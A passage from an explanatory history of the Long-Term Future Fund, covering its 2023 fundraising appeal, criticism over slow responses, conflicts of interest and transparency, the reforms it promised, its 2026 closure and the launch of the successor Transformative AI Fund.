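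Another prospective donor had noticed that the fund appeared to have $2 million in the bank. Zhang replied that the balance was about $1.8 million, but that it included money for grants the managers had promised and not yet paid. The reply persuaded the donor, and it is consistent with the reserves of about $1 million that the managers reported elsewhere that summer.

In the harshest criticism posted under EA Funds' announcement on the EA Forum, a longtime donor described the LTFF and EAIF as a "slush fund" from which Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures paid their friends. The donor later added that this impression might be out of date, or unfair to the LTFF in particular. They also complained that the EAIF had paid students to organise university groups that volunteers could have run. Others replied that student organisers were mostly too young and unknown to be grantmakers' friends,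 that groups with paid organisers seemed to achieve more, and that the EAIF had stopped funding university groups.

The donor's criticism of the LTFF drew on their experience in research on airborne disease. They thought effective altruists looked for expertise among people who shared their values, even though the leading specialists were elsewhere. A member of the fund's staff asked for examples of bad grants or mistaken rejections, but the donor did not want to argue about individual grants in public, so the charge of favouritism remained unsupported. The point about expertise was stronger, because EA Funds acknowledged in its appeal that the LTFF had no technical expert in biosecurity.

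The LTFF tried to limit conflicts of interest while fundraising on Manifund, where some users had budgets to give away on behalf of larger donors. It asked those users not to donate to it if they had received LTFF money in the past year or expected to apply for it soon. It also asked Manifund not to promote the appeal, because the LTFF had funded Manifold Markets, Manifund's parent organisation.

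One LessWrong user said they would have given $300,000–400,000 immediately, about a third of what the LTFF raised in its first two weeks of fundraising, but feared that money for AI safety ended up advancing AI capabilities. The user also objected that several people named in the appeal had ties to the AI company Anthropic.

### What the appeal raised

By 13 September the LTFF had about $1.1 million in donations and highly credible promises, and the EAIF had about $500,000. In an update posted as Linch, Zhang calculated that the match raised these totals to $3.3 million and $1.5 million. Over six months, that would let the LTFF spend about $550,000 a month against a target of $1 million, and the EAIF $250,000 against a target of $800,000. Zhang no longer considered either fund very short of money for those six months, although both could still make good grants with more.

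Some of the money came through Manifund, where Evan Hubinger, a former LTFF manager, committed the rest of his regranting budget to the fund. He noted that giving it to an established grantmaker somewhat defeated the purpose of regranting.

By 21 December, donors had given the $1.75 million in eligible donations needed to receive Open Philanthropy's full $3.5 million match. The LTFF had therefore secured at least $5.25 million, or 85% of its target. But its monthly spending from May 2023 to March 2024 averaged about half the target rate. That average includes the months before the money arrived, but it is also consistent with Habryka's view that the fund was short of staff as well as money.

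The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which had depended much more heavily on Open Philanthropy, had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by the same date. On 2 January 2024 it reported having claimed about $1.5 million, and its staff did not expect to claim the full amount without many more donors.

Open Philanthropy kept paying some of the running costs. In December 2023, Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, awarded $5.03 million for operating expenses and for both funds to regrant (*Effective Altruism Funds*, 2023). The grant record does not mention the matches, but the two had reached $4.8 million by then, so they probably account for most of the award.

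In November 2024, *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024) reported that the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) had $3.3 million available and no significant need for more. By May 2025 the fund was asking for donations again, partly because Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from some areas and established organisations were applying to the EAIF instead.

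## Slow replies, part-time staff and the promised reforms, 2023 to 2026

The matching deal brought the Long-Term Future Fund most of the money it had asked for, but the fund still relied on a few people with other jobs to read applications. Its median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which Bergal called very unstable. The figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited months. Esben Kran, a commenter, asked for the full distribution of response times and separate figures for accepted applications, but the managers gave neither in the thread.

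### Where applications stalled

The chair assigned each application to a fund manager, who generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund. In the Ask Us Anything by Linch and colleagues, Habryka estimated the managers' combined time at 1.5 full-time equivalents. If a full-time post is 1,800 hours a year, they had about three hours for each application, including the ones they rejected and all the correspondence.

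Bergal's second opinions were another bottleneck. They took longest when a new manager had assessed the application. There were many new managers because five permanent ones had left between June 2020 and August 2023. Zhang attributed some of the fund's problems to Bergal's uncertainty over whether work for the LTFF did more good than work for Open Philanthropy. This puzzled him because he thought the fifth hour of work each week at the LTFF should matter more than the fortieth at a much larger organisation.

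Rolling applications made the delays worse. Under the old rounds, managers could set aside a few busy weeks, but now every application had its own deadline, and nobody had formal authority over the managers. The fund already sent automatic reminders, but Zhang thought that once managers had ignored one deadline, they found it easier to ignore the next. He wanted to clear the backlog and then make particular people responsible for following up with colleagues about their deadlines. This was one of the fund's four highest priorities, though not the first.

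The shortage of money caused further delays. Managers held applications that met the old funding bar but not the new one, in case donations arrived, and tried to interest other funders in them. Daniel Eth noticed that managers also deliberated longer, because a higher bar meant choosing between better projects. Zhang was prioritising fundraising over replying to applicants. One commenter suggested publishing the waiting applications with their scores so that donors could fund them directly. Parikh offered an anonymised example, which would have shown donors the kinds of projects that were waiting but not let them fund one.

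JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, commented under calebp's August 2023 update that his experience with EA Funds was a significant part of his decision to close the organisation. He gave no details. Parikh apologised and asked for feedback.

### The dispute over the basics

Ryan Carey made the fullest public criticism of the delays in the Ask Us Anything, after Zhang said the average wait was about two months. He said this average presumably included many easy decisions. The website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and he understood that applicants who waited longer than that might have to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening. He accepted that the LTFF should probably receive some money for the time being, but he thought that if it could not manage the basics, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere.

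Zhang called this "very fair" and apologised for the website. He said that people had been talking about replacing the LTFF since he joined in early 2022. He had become more pessimistic about the replacements, which was one reason he was now working on the fund nearly full-time. He suggested that donors who cared about speed consider Manifund.

Parikh thought the criticism was unfair. Applicants made similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview, and Parikh doubted that Carey could know the LTFF was slower than average. Parikh agreed that the fund should tell applicants more accurately how long they would wait, but did not think that doing so earlier would have raised the fund's impact by more than 10%.

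Abraham Rowe, who had long experience raising money for non-profits, supported Parikh. He guessed that a funder that replied in two months was faster than about 80% of institutional funders, and that traditional funders averaged three to six months. He also had the impression that EA Funds was, on average, the fastest of the funders Parikh had named. These were guesses, but they make it unlikely that the LTFF was unusually slow. Carey's point about the website still holds, because an applicant deciding whether to accept a job needs a date they can rely on.

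Habryka argued in the fund's defence that it would have been handling the basics very well if its grant volume had not grown about fivefold in one to two years. Carey accepted that a temporary surge of that size could cause serious disruption. Another commenter replied that a surge lasting eight months to two years gave the fund enough time to adapt. By the fund's own counts, applications grew by a factor of two and a half to four, depending on the starting date.

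Zhang and Parikh talked privately and found that they meant different things by "the basics". Parikh was comparing the LTFF with other funders, while Zhang was thinking of how often he felt, as a manager, that he was not on top of the work. Bergal proposed that the fund go back to rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a chair, within a few months.

### Fewer reports and a narrow circle

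Bergal had already given up some transparency to cope with the workload. The LTFF used to publish reports with detailed reasons for its grants, but she stopped requiring them and replaced them with a database. She also let grantees ask the fund not to list them publicly. She had hoped that managers would write up grants voluntarily, but later thought it obvious that few would without encouragement. She thought adding to public knowledge would mean making fewer good grants, and she still preferred to make more grants.

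That choice left outsiders with less material for judging a small group with considerable power. Kagan had noticed how much managers relied on personal networks. She left the fund because of her work on the board of Effective Ventures after the FTX collapse, and she did not return, partly because she had become sceptical of moving money mainly within those networks with little supervision. She thought the LTFF had recruited managers from too narrow a pool and should hire people with more time and less expertise. EA Funds, by contrast, thought managers judged grants better because they spent most of their time on research or running organisations.

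The fund returned to longer reports once it had to raise its own money. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, was the full version of its report on the previous eleven months. It explained several grants at length and gave some results. For example, Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. He published several papers, was accepted to four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and graduated early, leaving part of the grant unspent.

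They were also open about disagreements. Two of the managers who examined a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites doubted that it met the bar, but it passed the vote. The fund tended to approve a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it believed this would find more exceptional projects than relying on consensus. Habryka supported the website grant mainly because he had heard of many people helped by the recipients' earlier work. Grantmakers get that kind of evidence through their acquaintances, which was close to what worried Kagan.

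Even in this report, 25 grantees were anonymous and another 13 had asked for no public report. Together they received about $1.3 million, roughly a quarter of the money paid out. Zhang had become slightly less favourable to anonymous grants, suspecting that some people requested privacy only because having their grants made public was a nuisance, though another manager disagreed. The LTFF seems not to have published a payout report since.

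### What became of the 2023 promises

The most important reform EA Funds listed in its August 2023 appeal was a full-time chair. Zhang wanted someone with deep technical knowledge of alignment who was also reliable, because a slow chair held up everyone else. The salary offered was $120,000 to $240,000 a year, and the job would begin with a three-month trial. Parikh expected the job to be hard to fill because few people had grantmaking experience, strong candidates had other valuable work, and some feared that a connection with effective altruism would harm their careers. Zhang also thought that a good chair would want to be sure of having enough money to distribute, but that the fund needed a good chair to raise it.

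By 21 November 2023 the fund had assessed a first batch of candidates but had not finished the search. In the 2024 report, Zhang and colleagues described the advertisement as mostly a historical curiosity, because they were no longer considering new applications. They listed Parikh as fund chair in one place and interim chair in another. No announcement of an outside appointment can be found, so the search probably failed. Parikh was still leading the LTFF when it closed.

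EA Funds also aimed to double each fund's staff from about five managers. Nine people signed the LTFF's 2024 report, and Zhang had joined full-time by then. But eight of the nine were already working on the fund when EA Funds made this promise, so the fund had added few people since. Undated notes by Austin and others on AI safety funders give a later figure of about five part-time managers.

The appeal gave two targets for response times. The one in the main text was a median of about two weeks, with 95% of applicants hearing back within four weeks, while the one in a footnote was 90% within three weeks. The fund does not seem to have published a later median to compare with these targets. The notes by Austin and others put the usual wait at two to six weeks and mention a recent switch to rounds, as Bergal had recommended, but the writers were unsure of several details. In late 2024 Zhang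 still described the form as open all year, and admitted that response times varied.

The workload had eased slightly by then. Zhang and colleagues counted 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024, or 75 a month, compared with 90 a month in early 2023. Effective Ventures was winding down, and calebp, Robinson and Howie (2025), in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, announced that EA Funds would rejoin the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The merger caused the next long delay. According to *EA organization updates May 2025* (2025), EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations in June and July, and anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until August, up to twelve weeks, for the process to begin.

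EA Funds did create a separate fund for donors who cared about AI but not about effective altruism or longtermism. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) opened quietly on 27 December, before it was fully ready, so that American donors could give before the tax year ended. It made grants for technical research, policy and training. At first it had roughly the same staff as the LTFF, so it gave donors another option but added little capacity to evaluate applications.

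The new fund also did most of the active grantmaking, in which managers look for projects instead of waiting for applications. It worked on building the field of information security for AI, the subject EA Funds had chosen in 2023. The work remained small and opportunistic, and in late 2024 Zhang still described expanding it as something the LTFF could do with more money.

There is little evidence of the other two reforms. EA Funds had been working with outside investigators to evaluate past grants and compare them with Open Philanthropy's, but it does not appear to have published any results. The accounts of outcomes in the 2024 report came from the fund itself, and included Zhang's view that work on sparse autoencoders, a method for picking out concepts inside an AI model, was among 2023's most meaningful advances in AI safety. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly objected that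 Anthropic's work on the method was much more valuable than that of independent researchers, some of whom the LTFF had funded. An outside evaluator might have been able to settle the question, which Zhang admitted lacking the expertise to do. EA Funds had also promised a separate announcement if it began taking a share of donations for running costs. No such announcement can be found, so it is unclear whether it ever took a share.

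### Zhang's case for keeping the fund

In late 2024 Zhang argued that something like the LTFF had to exist until other organisations could replace it. The fund supported early-career researchers outside the large AI companies and helped people move into work on catastrophic risks. It could also pay for unusual projects that more cautious funders avoided. Many larger funders did not make grants below several hundred thousand dollars.

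Zhang was particularly concerned about the influence of AI companies, which employed many of the people working on technical safety. A researcher who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticise it. Zhang did not think LTFF grants were nearly enough to counter this, but he thought having one funder that took the problem seriously was better than having none.

He estimated that the fund needed well over $1 million a year. At about $100,000 per person per year, $1 million pays for ten person-years of work. Split between training and research, that money might support five to ten people changing careers and two to five independent researchers, which he considered the minimum for the fund to be useful.

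Zhang acknowledged that training programmes had taken over some of this work, and expected to make fewer grants to people just starting out. But there had been serious talk in January 2022 of closing the LTFF, and nearly three years later many of the proposed replacements did not exist. That history is a good reason not to close a fund when its replacements are only planned. It is weaker evidence that the LTFF was the right organisation for this work. Zhang said the piece was not a complete case for donating, which would have required cost-effectiveness estimates.

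### The closure in August 2026

The merger brought in managers who wanted each fund to have full-time leadership. *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA's progress report on 2025, presents the merger and the hiring of Loïc Watine to direct EA Funds as steps towards more varied funding for effective altruism. Watine started in January 2026. He pointed to the Animal Welfare Fund, which had gone from raising roughly $3 million a year to $10 million in just over a year under a full-time head. He acknowledged that some applicants elsewhere had waited too long.

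An early version of Watine's *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*, from April 2026, mentioned plans to hire full-time leaders for the LTFF, who would write a new strategy and probably rename the fund. A later version referred only to grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. The plan for new leadership therefore predated the fund's closure by at least four months.

Parikh announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that the managers had decided to step back and close the fund. Many other grantmakers now supported technical safety, policy and career changes, and employees of AI companies were expected to give billions of dollars. Parikh did not think a shortage of time to evaluate applications was the main obstacle to using that money well. Parikh thought the field had more need of people who could notice neglected ideas and act on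 them, and that full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they had too little contact with research and with building organisations. This was an argument for the part-time model that Watine was replacing, although Parikh agreed that small grants inside CEA benefited from dedicated staff.

Managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders distribute money together.

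Parikh's third reason was legal and reputational. Some of the grants Parikh liked most went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to politics, and these took disproportionate time and created risk for CEA. Parikh had begun to avoid considering grants that CEA would find hard to administer. The problem predated the merger. Zhang had noted in 2023 that the fund's legal status might prevent it from supporting campaigns for legislation. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable and called the disagreement a matter of preference.

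The managers did not hand over the fund's name, because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people and a new team should earn its own. *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, EA Funds' notice on the fund's old page, presents the closure as EA Funds' decision, not the managers'. By then the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

About $3.7 million remained. Parikh and the other managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and gave about $0.9 million to the successor fund. They planned to distribute most of their share through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which expected to give away $15–25 million. There, evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion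 to how much each is giving away.

This arrangement sent LTFF money through a platform run by one of the LTFF's own managers. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee, worth at most about $140,000 on this sum. A commenter welcomed the waiver but thought the choice of recipients posed a more serious conflict, because in such a small field many of them would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. Parikh defended the arrangement by arguing that donors had trusted these managers in particular, so the relationships that created the conflict were part of what donors had chosen to fund.

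### The Transformative AI Fund

The successor opened on the same day. Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, became its full-time head. A second full-time grantmaker was to follow, with Parikh as an adviser. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the fund would focus on technical safety and AI governance, with a small minority of grants for subjects such as the possible sentience of digital minds. It would support work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlapped with AI.

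EA Funds' donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, lists the usual grant as $10,000 to $150,000 and describes grants above $300,000 as rare. That is close to the LTFF's range, but the fund's purpose is somewhat different. Its founders believed that the field had plenty of courses and fellowships for individuals but too few organisations that could employ them or absorb large donations. A first grant of $25,000 could decide whether someone tried to start such an organisation. The founders expected most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve enough to justify the rest.

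The new fund kept rolling applications, which had overwhelmed its predecessor's part-time staff. It would publish reports every quarter and include private grants in the totals even when it could not name the recipients. Giving What We Can accepted donations for the fund but did not recommend it.

EA Funds made quick and reliable replies one of the fund's top priorities, but would not announce a target until it was confident of meeting it. It warned that replies would be slower in the first few months. It promised to publish the first quarterly report, with an update on its metrics, before the end of 2026.
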